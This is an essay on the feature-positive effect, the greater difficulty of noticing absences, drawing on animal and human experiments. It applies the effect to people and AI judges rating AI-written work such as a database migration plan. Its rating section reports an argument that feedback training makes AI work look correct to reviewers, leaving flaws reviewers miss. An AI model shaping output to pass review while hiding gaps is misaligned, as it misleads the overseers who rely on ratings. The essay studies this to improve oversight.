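# The feature-positive effect and the difficulty of noticing what is absent

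## The effect and the question it raises about judging AI work

In the psychology of learning, the feature-positive effect is the finding that people and other animals learn a rule faster when the presence of a feature signals it than when the absence of that feature does. Researchers first described the effect in pigeons in the late 1960s and have since found it in monkeys, honeybees and adult humans, as Rassin (2023) recounts in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*. The effect may matter to companies that build AI systems and pay people to judge what those systems write, because some serious flaws in a plan or a report are omissions.

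### One plan, two flaws

Suppose a company wants to move its order database from an office machine to a cloud provider, and asks an AI system for a plan. AI systems already help with this kind of work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes software migrations that its engineers could not feasibly have completed without its models. The plan has forty steps. The company's engineers announce a few hours of downtime, stop taking orders, back up the old database, copy the data across and compare the record counts on both machines. They then switch the shop over, and wipe the old machine a week later.

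Suppose there are two versions of this plan. In version A, step 14 is meant to clear leftover test tables from the new machine, but the command has the old machine's address, so running it deletes the live orders. The rest of version A is correct, and it includes a step in which an engineer restores the backup onto a spare machine and checks that all the orders are there. In version B, every command is correct, but there is no restore step, so the engineers make a backup and never find out whether they can recover the data from it.

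Backups do fail in this way. The file may be cut short, or the key that decrypts it may be stored on the machine that failed. The gap in version B matters only if the move goes badly, and then the company discovers the problem when it needs the backup.

The wrong command in version A is a commission, a flaw in which the writer put down something wrong or invented. The absent restore test in version B is an omission, a flaw in which the writer left out something needed. Roughly, correcting or deleting words repairs a commission, while an omission needs new words. The same weakness can take either form. If version B had said "the team has verified the backup" when nobody had, the flaw would have been a commission, an invented fact that a reader could question. Version B also leaves out the company's history, but that isn't an omission because the plan doesn't need it. *An Experimental Comparison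 of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study in which people reviewed AI-written plans, likewise limits its "missing step" category to essential steps.

A reviewer can catch the wrong command by comparing the address in step 14 with the addresses elsewhere in the plan. That takes some skill, and a tired reviewer may well miss the error, but the evidence is on the page. Version B has no wrong line to find. A reviewer could correctly judge each of its forty steps to be right and still approve a plan that could lose the company's orders.

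### A rule about a missing triangle

The laboratory task behind the feature-positive effect is simple enough to try. Each card below has four symbols, and the task is to find the single rule that decides whether a card is good.

| Card | Symbols | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ X # T | good |
| 2 | X △ ○ # | not good |
| 3 | □ ★ T △ | not good |
| 4 | ○ ★ X T | good |
| 5 | △ X □ ○ | not good |
| 6 | ★ # □ ○ | good |
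| 7 | T # ★ X | good |
| 8 | # T △ ★ | not good |

In a puzzle where solvers must work out what makes a card good, the rule is that a card is good if it has no triangle. A solver who looks for a symbol that all the good cards share will not find one, because every symbol except the triangle appears on both good and bad cards. Psychologists call this a feature-negative task because the absence of a feature marks the correct case. If the rule were "good if there is a triangle", the task would be feature-positive, and every good card would show the symbol that makes it good. The feature-negative task is harder, which is odd because "good if no triangle" and "bad if triangle" are logically the same rule.

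In the laboratory, people see the cards one at a time, which makes the task harder than it is with the table. Rassin reports that in the best-known experiment with adults, people needed about 18 cards on average to find the rule when the good cards had the triangle, and about 63 when the good cards were the ones without it. *Concepts*, a Tufts University handout for a laboratory class, sets the same puzzle with digits. Students choose between numbers such as 724 and 639, and few find the rule when the right choice is always the number without a 4.

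Rassin lists several possible explanations, which he says nobody had properly tested: people are more used to causes that are present, recognising a symbol in view is easier than recalling one that has gone, and the list of things any card lacks is endless. The effect is also less uniform than it looks from the averages. It was small on Rassin's own pen-and-paper test, and three in five students in his first sample did not show it.

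A professional with a migration plan may not behave like a student with a stack of cards. The engineer has years of relevant knowledge but may never hear whether her judgement was right, whereas the student starts with no idea which symbols matter and gets a verdict after every guess. One study provides some direct evidence of a difference, as physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) contrasts that result with its own finding that language models miss omissions selectively.

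The feature-positive effect is easy to confuse with omission bias, the better-known tendency to judge harm from inaction less severely than equal harm from action. A manager shows omission bias if he blames version A's author more than version B's for the same lost orders, but he has to know about both flaws to do so. The feature-positive effect affects whether he notices the gap in the first place.

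Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, a rater might decide early that a plan is good and read the rest for reassurance. This bias may be related to the feature-positive effect, since Rassin found that students who chose to check a hunch directly scored higher on his test. But a person with no prior opinion about the cards can still fail to notice that the triangle is missing.

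### What the ratings are for

A rater is a person who scores or compares AI outputs, whether to evaluate a system or to train it. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), for example, experts received a request from their own occupation, with its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI systems. The tasks would take a professional seven hours on average. Grading one comparison took over an hour, and even so the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. A rater in this position has not done the work herself, so unless she works out what a full answer would contain, she has only the submissions to go by.

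Because expert hours are expensive, Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an AI judge, a language model that scores or criticises another system's output. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time. *WorkFactory* (2026), which presents a method for training AI agents on professional tasks, includes the instructions for a judge of this kind. The judge must consider correctness, completeness and usability, among other things, and treat missing or empty files as substantive failures. A missing file is easy to identify, but a step missing from an otherwise sound file falls under "completeness", a term that doesn't indicate where to look.

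Developers also use ratings to train AI systems, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters choose between two answers to the same request. Because human ratings are "costly, slow, and inconsistent" (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026), developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the AI system so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a constraint that keeps the system from drifting too far from its starting point during this last stage. Leading companies still use human choices. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) states that the company engages workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

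The arithmetic of the reward model shows what a missed omission does. If raters preferred answer y to answer y′ for a request x, the usual training loss is

−log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ),

where r is the score that the reward model gives and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Only the choice enters the formula; the rater's reasons do not. Suppose raters compare many pairs of migration plans that differ only in the restore test, and none of them registers the difference. They will pick each plan about half the time, and the reward model then does best by giving both the same score. Nothing in those ratings pushes the system towards testing backups. A wrong command that raters reliably catch, on the other hand, lowers the score of every plan that contains one.

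AI work was easier to rate when the systems were worse. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on remote-work projects, noted that evaluators could work fairly quickly because the agents' work often had glaring errors, and predicted that evaluation would take longer as the work improved. There are already signs of this. Anthropic says one weakness of Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry is a tendency to make mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluator METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

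*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises work to look correct to human judges, so the surviving mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but the reasoning also applies to other work that people find hard to judge. This conclusion comes from reasoning, not measurement. If raters find omissions harder to catch than errors of commission, omissions should be common among the surviving mistakes. Otherwise, the argument gives no special reason to worry about them.

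### Four things a rater has to do

To mark version B down for its missing restore test, a rater must have learned that untested backups are dangerous. She must also notice that the plan has a gap, think of the restore test that belongs there, and give its absence enough weight to change the score.

These can happen in any order. An engineer with a mental list of what a migration requires thinks of the restore test first, then looks for it and notices that it is missing. A less experienced reader may first feel that the plan goes from the backup to the switch-over rather quickly, and only then work out what should come between them.

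Any one of the four can fail while the others work. A junior developer who has only ever seen backups work may observe that version B has no restore test and see nothing wrong with that. A database administrator who once lost a weekend to a corrupt backup knows the test matters, but she is checking the plan command by command and doesn't notice that it's missing. Her manager feels uneasy about the fallback arrangements but can't say what is wrong with them. Another reviewer writes "no restore test?" in the margin but still gives the plan nine out of ten because the rest is so good.

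All of these people approve version B, and we cannot tell why from the score alone. A checklist with a line for a tested backup would probably help the administrator and the manager, but it would do little for the reviewer who had already written the problem down.

Some experimental evidence supports dividing the difficulty this way. *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence* (2014), an earlier paper by Rassin, found that the effect shrinks when the experimenter tells people that the answer may lie in something absent. Knowing only that an absence can matter therefore helps, even though the solver still has to work out which symbol is missing.

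*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar series of failures in people checking an AI system's work. In the study, 36 participants built small Python functions with a coding agent, which in some tasks produced a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, but examined a risk connected with the task's requirements in only 40. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, in 30 they recognised it, and in 26 they fixed it (the other two fixes came by a different route). In five cases, a participant had the evidence but did not see what it meant. Participants usually did not sense that something had gone wrong, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

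Those stages differ from the four above, and the defects were in code rather than in a plan. One defect did resemble an omission, because the agent's code in a billing task failed to subtract refunds. Participants fixed it 75% of the time, the best result for any task. But they had a written brief with every requirement in it, which they could reopen at any time and check the code against. The reader of a migration plan has no such list unless someone has already thought of what should be on it.

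## Learning from a present feature and from a missing one

Most research on the feature-positive effect is about how a learner discovers that an absence matters. A pigeon, a rat or a student sees a series of cases, learns the outcome of each, and has to work out what separates the good cases from the bad.

### Pigeons and a dot

H. M. Jenkins and his student Robert Sainsbury, psychologists at McMaster University, published the original pigeon experiments in 1969 and 1970. The pigeon stands in front of a key, a small panel in the wall of its box that lights up and registers pecks. Reberg and Leclerc (1977), in *A feature positive effect in conditioned suppression*, describe a typical version with two displays, a plain lighted key and the same lighted key with a small dot on it.

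The bird first learns to peck at the lighted key for food. The two displays then appear one at a time, in a mixed order, with a pause between them. In the feature-positive group, pecking at the dotted key brings food and pecking at the plain key brings nothing. In the feature-negative group, the reverse is true. The experimenters count the pecks at each display. A bird that has solved the problem pecks only at the display that brings food.

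Birds learned the feature-positive task easily. Birds on the feature-negative task usually kept pecking at both displays, even after extensive training, and Sainsbury's (1969) doctoral thesis, *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, states that they did not learn the task. Yet both groups saw the same two displays, and the dot was an equally reliable guide for each. Poor eyesight can't explain the difference either, because the successful birds evidently saw the dot.

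Later researchers found the effect in other animals and in people from childhood to university age. In *Feature-positive and feature-negative discrimination learning maintained by negative reinforcement in rhesus monkeys* (McCoy and Yanko, 1983), monkeys pressed panels to escape or avoid a shock. They learned more readily when the odd red panel among the green ones marked the trials on which pressing worked.

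Reberg and Leclerc used 16 rats, which pressed a lever for food while a light, a tone or both came on for a minute. For the feature-positive half, the two together ended in a brief shock and one of them alone was safe. For the feature-negative half, the single signal ended in a shock and the combination was safe. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing, so the researchers used lever pressing to measure what each rat expected. All the rats came to fear the dangerous signal at about the same rate, but the feature-positive rats went back to pressing during the safe one much earlier. One of the feature-negative groups showed hardly any difference between the two signals until the last four of 32 days. Every rat made some progress, whereas most pigeons do not.

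*Production and perception rules underlying visual patterns* describes an experiment that comes a little closer to checking work for faults. Eight pigeons saw patterned images, some of which had a patch in the wrong colour. Birds rewarded with food for pecking at flawed images learned faster than birds rewarded for pecking at flawless ones. For the slower birds, the flaw was the missing feature, since its absence signalled food. None of the birds learned to spot flaws in the arrangement of the pattern, even after 165 sessions. All the flaws were visible on the screen, so the experiment tested whether the birds noticed errors of commission.

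### Where the birds peck

Jenkins and Sainsbury explained their result with the simultaneous-discrimination theory. While a display is lit, a bird can peck at the dot or at the plain part of the key, so it has a choice between two targets that are in view together.

In the feature-positive task, food is available every time the dot appears, but only half the time the plain part of the key appears, because the plain part is there on every trial. Looney and Griffin (1978), in *A sequential feature-positive effect using tone as the distinguishing feature*, set out the argument as follows. The bird gradually moves its pecks to the dot, which is the better predictor. It then has no target when the plain key lights up, so it stops pecking.

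On the feature-negative task, the dot never comes with food, while the plain part of the display comes with food half the time. The bird shifts its pecking from the dot to the plain part, which is on both displays. It uses what it has learned about the dot to decide where to peck, although the task is to decide whether to peck.

Sainsbury tested the theory in three experiments. In the first, he checked whether feature-positive birds concentrate their pecks on the feature, and in the second, whether feature-negative birds avoid it. In the third, he made the displays compact, which should shrink the effect if it depends on a bird being able to peck at one part of the display and ignore the rest. The results of all three supported the theory.

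Filip de Duarte's thesis, *Effect of number and location of negative trials* (1977), which Jenkins supervised, tracked more closely where birds pecked. The key had four square sections, each of which recorded its own pecks. The rewarded display might show two stars and a dot, and the unrewarded one three stars. The dot moved from trial to trial, and the rewarded display led to food wherever the bird pecked. Even so, birds that saw both displays came to peck almost entirely at the dot. She notes that this shift typically happens before pecking at the unrewarded display falls by much, as the theory requires.

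The unrewarded trials were important to the birds' learning. Her pigeons initially preferred dots to stars, so when the star was the feature, birds that saw only the rewarded display kept avoiding the star. Birds developed a strong preference for it only when she put a long run of unrewarded trials between two runs of rewarded ones.

If the theory is right, the size of the feature should matter, because a bird can peck at a key without attending to a small dot in the corner but can hardly ignore a large mark. Looney and Griffin cite experiments by Morris (1977), who found the effect only when a small feature appeared with a relatively large common element. Pigeons showed the usual effect when the feature was a black line that covered 0.5% of the display, but when the line covered 7%, the feature-negative birds learned faster.

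Looney and Griffin used a feature that a pigeon cannot peck, a tone. Their key turned green on every trial, and the tone signalled food for some of their 20 birds and no food for the others. When the tone came just before the green light, the birds showed the usual effect, taking 4.8 sessions on average to learn if the tone meant food and 8.6 if it meant no food. When the tone and the light came together, the order reversed. Birds for which the tone meant no food learned in 7.6 sessions, while those for which it meant food hardly pecked at the key, and two of the five practically never did. The theory can accommodate this, since the best predictor of food was not on the key, but it is hard to know what a bird has learned if it doesn't peck.

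The theory leaves open whether presence has an advantage of its own. In the standard experiment, neither the dot nor the food appears during the pauses between trials, so anything present is a better predictor of food than anything absent. Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, removed the pauses. Their key stayed green throughout the session, and the signal for food was a white square that either appeared on the key or disappeared from it. In one version, the signal took up about a fifth of the session. The researchers compared pecks during the signal with pecks during comparable periods without it. By the fourth day, all seven birds for which the square's appearance signaled food were making at least 90% of these pecks during the signal. Only one of the seven birds for which its disappearance signaled food had reached that level. Appearance also beat disappearance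 when the signal was a tone, so the birds were not just pecking at something that looked like grain. Hearst and Wolff concluded that mere presence plays a part, and suggested that the reason may be biological.

### Adults with cards and letters

The card puzzle with the triangle comes from Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980), who tested the two rules on separate groups of adults. Unlike most pigeons, the adults did find the negative rule. Rassin reports that they needed an average of 62.9 cards to find it, about three and a half times the 17.8 cards needed for the positive rule.

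The people with the negative rule could have made their task easier by asking what the bad cards had in common. Instead, they seem to have looked only at the good cards to work out what made a card good.

Richardson and Massel (1982) gave both kinds of rule to the same people, so any difference could not be due to one group being slower. A participant might have to discover that the good cases had the letter A, and in another problem that the good cases had no E. According to Rassin, people needed 39 trials when the letter was present and 59 when it was missing. The gap is smaller than in the earlier study, but the tasks differed too much for a close comparison.

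Richardson and Massel also found that the effect disappeared if people learned the positive rule first and then the negative rule with the same letter. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in considering the right letter as a possible clue. If the same holds outside the laboratory, an engineer who has worked with restore tests and seen what they are for should learn that a plan without one is weak more easily than someone who has never come across them.

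The feature can also be a relation. McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986), in *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, used cards on which two letters on one side either matched or did not. Adults solved the problem in significantly fewer trials when the cards they had to pick out were the ones with matching letters. A plan can also have a relation as a feature, such as a check coming after the step it is meant to check.

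It is not obvious whether a rater's task is feature-positive or feature-negative, because the same way of sorting plans can be stated as either kind of rule. "Approve the plan if it has a restore test" is feature-positive, and "reject the plan if it has no restore test" is feature-negative. A rater who awards points for the good things she finds is closer to following the first rule, while one who looks for reasons to reject a plan is closer to the second. None of these experiments involved reading a plan, so they don't show how much that difference matters in practice.

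### A learning rule and four trials

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the most influential mathematical account of this kind of learning in 1972. In their model, each feature has a strength, which is the amount of reward that a learner expects from it. The learner adds up the strengths of all the features present, compares the total with what actually happens, and corrects the strengths by a fraction of the error. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* gives the rule in a form equivalent to

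new wᵢ = wᵢ + λ fᵢ (y − ŷ),

where wᵢ is the strength of feature i, λ is the learning rate, y is the outcome (1 for food and 0 for none) and ŷ is the total that the learner expected. The term fᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. An absent feature therefore gets no correction, however large the error.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.3, all strengths start at zero, and the trial with food comes first in each pair. In the feature-positive task, the first trial shows the dotted key and food arrives. The bird expected 0 and got 1, so the key and the dot each gain 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The second trial shows the plain key and no food comes. The bird expected 0.30 and got 0, so the key loses 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 and falls to 0.21. The dot stays at 0.30 because it was absent from that trial.

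In the feature-negative task, the first trial shows the plain key with food, and only the key gains 0.30. The second shows the dotted key without food. The bird again expected 0.30, so the key and the dot each lose 0.09, which leaves the key at 0.21 and the dot at −0.09. A negative strength means that the dot reduces the bird's expectation of food. Two more trials of the same kind give these values:

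| After trial | Feature-positive: key | Feature-positive: dot | Feature-negative: key | Feature-negative: dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (food) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 2 (no food) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| 3 (food) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| 4 (no food) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.34 | −0.20 |

A bird on the feature-positive task now expects 0.70 from the dotted key and 0.25 from the plain one, a difference of about 0.45. A bird on the feature-negative task expects 0.34 from the plain key and 0.14 from the dotted one, a difference of about 0.20. If pecking follows expectation, the first bird already tells the displays apart more than twice as well as the second.

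Both displays include the key, so they differ only in the strength of the dot, which can be positive or negative. In the feature-positive task, the dot gains strength from the first meal. In the feature-negative task, it can only lose strength, and only when the bird expects food and doesn't get it, so the bird must learn to expect food from the key before the dot can lose any. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review of research on pigeons, describes the same two stages as typical of any learner that corrects its errors in this way. Reberg and Leclerc give a similar explanation for their rats.

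The model also cannot represent "no dot means food". A bird that learns as the model describes solves the feature-negative task indirectly, by learning that the key predicts food and that the dot cancels that prediction.

The same arithmetic applies to a junior developer who reads migration plans and later hears which ones lost data. Suppose that plans tend to lose data only when they lack a restore test. If she learns by this rule, she comes to distrust the steps in a failed plan but learns nothing about the missing restore test. She learns the test's value only when a plan that includes one succeeds after she expected it to fail. If few of the plans she sees have a restore test, she will learn this slowly. People can also read a report on what went wrong, and a good report would name the missing test.

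### Why no theory covers everything

The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts a delay. After ten pairs of trials, the calculated differences are 0.83 and 0.74, and both keep rising towards 1. This matches the results for rats, which were slow on the feature-negative task but improved, but not those for pigeons, which according to Reberg and Leclerc virtually never master it.

The model also does not account for the large black line that reversed the effect. A higher learning rate is the natural way to represent a more conspicuous feature. If the rate for the dot rises to 0.6 and the rate for the key stays at 0.3, the difference after two pairs is 0.71 in the feature-positive task and 0.34 in the feature-negative task. Both tasks become easier, but the feature-positive task is still much easier than the other. The model is, however, consistent with Hearst and Wolff's result, because its arithmetic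 does not depend on pauses between trials.

John Pearce's configural model, a well-known rival, has a different problem. In its simplest form, with the same learning rate for both displays, it predicts that the two tasks are equally hard. *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* explains that whole combinations of cues gain and lose strength in Pearce's model, whereas separate features do in Rescorla and Wagner's. The dotted key and the plain key are therefore two units, and some of the strength of each carries over to the other because they look alike. The model predicts equal difficulty because this resemblance is the same whichever display brings food.

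The simultaneous-discrimination theory explains the pigeons' outright failure and the effect of the feature's size. But it concerns a bird choosing where to peck, and is difficult to extend to a rat listening to a tone or a student looking at a card. Reberg and Leclerc suggest that intensity may explain their rats' results, since a light and a tone together are more intense than either alone, and animals tend to learn faster when the more intense signal is the one that matters. Intensity can't explain the effect with cards on which every symbol is equally bold.

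Lotz and colleagues, who studied the effect in adults in 2012, came to a similar view. In a passage that Rassin quotes, they call the effect robust and say it is "particularly frustrating" that no single theory of learning offers a wholly satisfactory explanation unless it assumes that people pay more attention to relevant stimuli than to irrelevant ones.

The feature-positive effect may not have a single explanation. Looney and Griffin cite Hearst's warning that examples of the effect could be only superficially related and might need separate analyses. A pigeon that keeps pecking at the plain part of a key and a student who never thinks to ask what is missing from a card both do badly on a feature-negative task, but possibly for different reasons, and only the student's mistake resembles anything a rater does.

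### How much people differ

Rassin wanted to know whether some people are more prone to the effect than others, so he built a test that gives each person a score. It has ten pages, and each page shows ten rows of symbols, some with a picture of a cat. The task is to work out what predicts the cat. On five pages the presence of a particular symbol, such as a star, predicts it, and on the other five the absence of one does. The instructions give no hint that an absence could be the answer.

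In the first sample of 82 students, people solved an average of 2.93 of the five presence problems and 2.52 of the five absence problems. About 40% did better on presence, 40% did equally well on both, and 20% did better on absence. The average difference was statistically significant but small, and well below the threefold gap in the card experiment. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that all ten rows stay on the page, so nobody has to remember a symbol they can no longer see.

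The 40% with no difference are hard to interpret. Students who solved all ten problems and students who solved none both have a difference of zero, which shows little about whether they find absences harder. There were probably many such students. Rassin reports a standard deviation of 2.19 for the absence problems, which is possible on a scale from 0 to 5 only if at least three in five students solved either all of them or none. Students seem either to have realized that a missing symbol could be the answer, and then been able to use that idea on every page, or never to have thought of it.

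The score is also an unreliable measure of an individual. When 66 students took the test twice, five weeks apart, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.34. Some of the 20% who did better on absence may have done so by chance. Rassin hoped that the test might one day help employers select people for work in which missing something has serious consequences, such as screening for disease. The correlation is too low for a company to sensibly use the test to choose its raters.

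Results with children conflict. Sainsbury reported the effect in children in 1971. In the 1980s, another researcher tried to reproduce it with preschoolers, using similar materials and procedures, but most children on the feature-negative task made no errors. College students in the same series of experiments did show the effect. One suggestion was that the effect appears only when a task is moderately difficult for the people doing it.

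In a 1976 study, children made many more errors when a wrong choice ended the trial without feedback than when they were told "no", and the later experiments partly confirmed this. A rater who never hears how the plans she approved turned out is in much the same position as the children who weren't told "no".

### Telling people that something may be missing

If people fail because the idea of an absence never occurs to them, giving them the idea should help. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, a warning gave people that idea and reduced the effect. Rassin used an early version of the cat problems, and the result fits the all-or-none pattern in the later scores.

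Practice has a similar influence. In another experiment from Rassin's laboratory, people saw an example and then worked through five problems of the same type. For some, the answer was always a present symbol, and for others it was always an absent one. Both groups got better at the type of problem they had practised. Those who had practised on present symbols also became more inclined to favour confirming evidence in a later, seemingly unrelated task.

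A line in the instructions telling raters that something may be missing may not be enough. Rassin's puzzles were unusually well suited to such a hint because they used just seven symbols, and whichever one was missing from the rows with the cat was visible in other rows on the same page. A solver who knew that an absence could be the answer could check the symbols one by one. A rater would be closer to that position if she had a second migration plan beside the first, and the second one included the restore test.

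## Noticing what is missing in pictures, scenes and sentences

An engineer who has learned that untested backups are dangerous still has to notice when a backup plan has no restore test. Psychologists have studied noticing separately from learning, often by telling people exactly what to look for. Even then, people tend to find a missing feature more slowly than a present one, or to overlook it more often. But the difference depends on what is being compared, and in some experiments it disappears or reverses.

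### A circle without a line

Treisman and Souther (1985), in *Search Asymmetry*, gave eight students cards with 1, 6 or 12 scattered circles. In one task, the students looked for a circle with a short vertical line through its lowest point among plain circles. In the other, they looked for a plain circle among circles with the line. Half the cards had a target. The students pressed one key if they found it and another if they decided it wasn't there.

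The table gives the extra time that each additional circle cost them, in thousandths of a second.

| What they looked for | Card with a target | Card without a target |
|---|---|---|
| Circle with a line | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Plain circle | 19.7 | 38.9 |

The circle with the line seems to jump out, and it hardly matters how many plain circles surround it. The plain circle takes longer to find with each circle added to the card. Each extra circle adds about twice as much time when there is no target, as one would expect if people check the circles one by one. They find a target about halfway through on average, but have to check every circle before they can say there isn't one. Students missed 13.9% of the plain circles on the 12-circle cards, while their error rates on all other cards were below 4%.

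Both tasks require people to tell the same two shapes apart, so the shapes can't explain the difference. Treisman and Souther explained it with feature-integration theory, which Treisman had helped to develop. According to the theory, the visual system registers simple features such as lines and colours across the whole scene at once, with a separate map for each feature. When the target is the circle with a line, any activity in the map for vertical lines is enough to show that it is on the card, and the viewer doesn't need to locate it. When the target is the plain circle, that map is active all over the card, so the viewer has to attend to each circle in turn to find the one without a line.

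However, absence is not always hard to find. Treisman and Souther found that people could spot an item that was not green among green ones about as easily as a green item among red and black ones. An item that isn't green has to be another colour, so people could look for red or black instead. The missing line had no such substitute, and neither does a restore test missing from the plan.

Other researchers have found search asymmetries that don't involve a missing part. Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, cite the example of a back-to-front N, which is easier to find among normal Ns than a normal N is among back-to-front ones. Both letters have the same three strokes, but one is unfamiliar. Treisman and Souther knew of similar results and thought that people reject familiar letters faster. Later models attribute search asymmetries to differences in how the visual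 signals from the two items vary, and don't treat presence as special.

Experiments by Mazor and colleagues show that absence can be harder to judge even without a search, though the researchers did not try to settle that dispute. They flashed a single symbol, such as a Q or an O, and asked people which it was and how confident they were. People were slower and less confident when they answered O, the letter without the tail. There were no other letters to check, so a one-by-one search can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also predicted that confidence would be a poorer guide to accuracy for the O than for the Q, reasoning that people assume absence by default. That prediction failed, and they concluded that the cause probably lies in early visual processing.

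### Added and deleted details

A rater who reads a revised plan may have to compare it with her memory of the previous draft. Agostinelli, Sherman, Fazio and Hearst studied a simple version of this task in 1986, using line drawings. *Recognition of added and deleted details in scripts* (Maki, 1989) describes their two experiments.

In one experiment, people saw drawings of many objects without knowing that a memory test would follow. They later saw the objects again, some with a part added or removed, such as a car's bumper, and said whether each drawing was the same or changed. They noticed additions more often than deletions. Seeing the original drawings more often helped them notice additions but not deletions, which they detected no better than chance even after six viewings.

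In the other experiment, the researchers told people about the test in advance, showed them just one object, and tested them almost immediately. This time, people noticed deletions more often than additions.

Agostinelli and colleagues had predicted the reversal. They argued that people take one of the two drawings as the standard and check its parts against the other. People who haven't been warned about the test use the drawing in front of them as the standard. They can see an added bumper and ask whether the earlier car had one, but nothing in the drawing prompts them to ask about a bumper that has been removed. People who expect a test use the remembered drawing instead. They go through the parts they remember, including the bumper, and find that it has gone. They are more likely to miss an added part, because it isn't among the things they check.

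The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the warning, the number of objects and the delay all at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the reversal was due to the warning. Other results are mixed. *The Feature Positive Effect in Legal Decision Making* (Eerland, 2012) describes studies in which both children and adults found more additions than deletions, even though their task was to find the difference between a picture they had just studied and a second one. Mondy and Coltheart, in *Detection and identification of change in naturalistic scenes*, note that with drawings of whole scenes, some researchers found that people identified deleted parts of objects better than added ones, while others found an advantage for additions when whole objects were added or deleted.

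Maki tested whether people also notice additions more easily than deletions in written material. Her 32 students read descriptions of six everyday activities, such as making a meal at home, with 24 actions in each. Some actions were general ("She poured the beverages") and others included a detail ("She poured the milk"). Either ten minutes or a week later, the students saw the actions again and said whether each was the same or changed. Maki told them before the test that details might have been added or deleted.

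The table shows how often they answered "changed".

| Action at the test | After ten minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Detail added | 85% | 72% |
| Detailed and unchanged | 26% | 39% |
| Detail deleted | 61% | 34% |
| General and unchanged | 26% | 26% |

After a week, students correctly called 34% of the actions with a deleted detail "changed", but they also wrongly said this of 26% of the actions that had been general all along. With a false-alarm rate that high, they could barely tell the two apart. They were much better at telling an added detail from one that had been there from the start.

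Students noticed surprising details more easily than unsurprising ones when Maki added them, but not when she removed them. They were more likely to spot an added mention of champagne than one of milk, but missed the removal of either about equally often.

In a further experiment, Maki let people choose between the general and the detailed version of each action, so they no longer had to recall the detail. They still did worse on actions that had originally included a detail. Failing to recall the detail therefore can't fully explain why people miss deletions. Maki suggests that people remember the gist, and that a general statement fits the gist of a detailed one. If so, a rater who had read "back up the database and test the backup" in one draft of a plan might accept "back up the database" in the next as unchanged. A program that marks differences between drafts would show her the deletion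 as clearly as any addition.

### Missing letters and words

When people proofread, they can compare the text with what they know of spelling and grammar. Eerland describes an experiment Healy published in 1981, in which people circled the spelling errors in two prose passages. Some errors lacked part of the correct letter, such as a "c" in place of an "e", and others had something extra, such as an "o" in place of a "c". People overlooked more of the errors in which part of the letter was missing. These errors were still commissions in the sense used here, because a wrong letter was on the page. Only a stroke was absent, so the task is more like searching for a circle without a line than searching for a missing step.

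Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018), in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, removed whole words. They tracked the eye movements of 51 students as they read sentences one at a time. After most sentences the students answered a question about the meaning, but after 36 they were asked whether anything had been wrong with the sentence. A quarter of those 36 sentences had no error. The rest had a missing "the" ("Amanda jumped off swing"), a repeated "the" or a repeated noun.

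Students noticed the missing "the" 67.5% of the time and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the correct sentences. They noticed the repeated noun 90.2% of the time but the repeated "the" only 45.8% of the time. The omission was easier to catch than the repeated "the" but harder than the repeated noun, so the kind of word matters too. The researchers didn't test a missing noun, which would have been a fairer comparison with the repeated noun.

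Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why readers missed the omissions. Neither slower readers nor those who scored higher on the questions about meaning were better at noticing them. Looking directly at the words on both sides of the gap raised the share of omissions noticed only from 64% to 71%.

Other groups did worse. In *Readers do not strongly rely on full-context information*, Huang and Staub (2022) removed a wider range of short function words, and online readers missed between 40% and 47% of the gaps. Their earlier review, *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions* (2021), describes a small study of 17 children aged seven and eight, who noticed the missing "the" 31% of the time and also objected to 17% of the correct sentences. The children read slowly and rarely skipped the important words, so reading every word is not enough to notice that one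 is missing.

In the review, Huang and Staub favour an explanation that Gibson and colleagues proposed in 2013. Readers know that texts contain slips and that their own eyes make mistakes, so they unconsciously work out what the writer probably meant. In symbols,

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended).

The probability that the writer intended a certain sentence, given the words the reader saw, depends on how likely that sentence was in the first place and how easily a slip could have turned it into those words.

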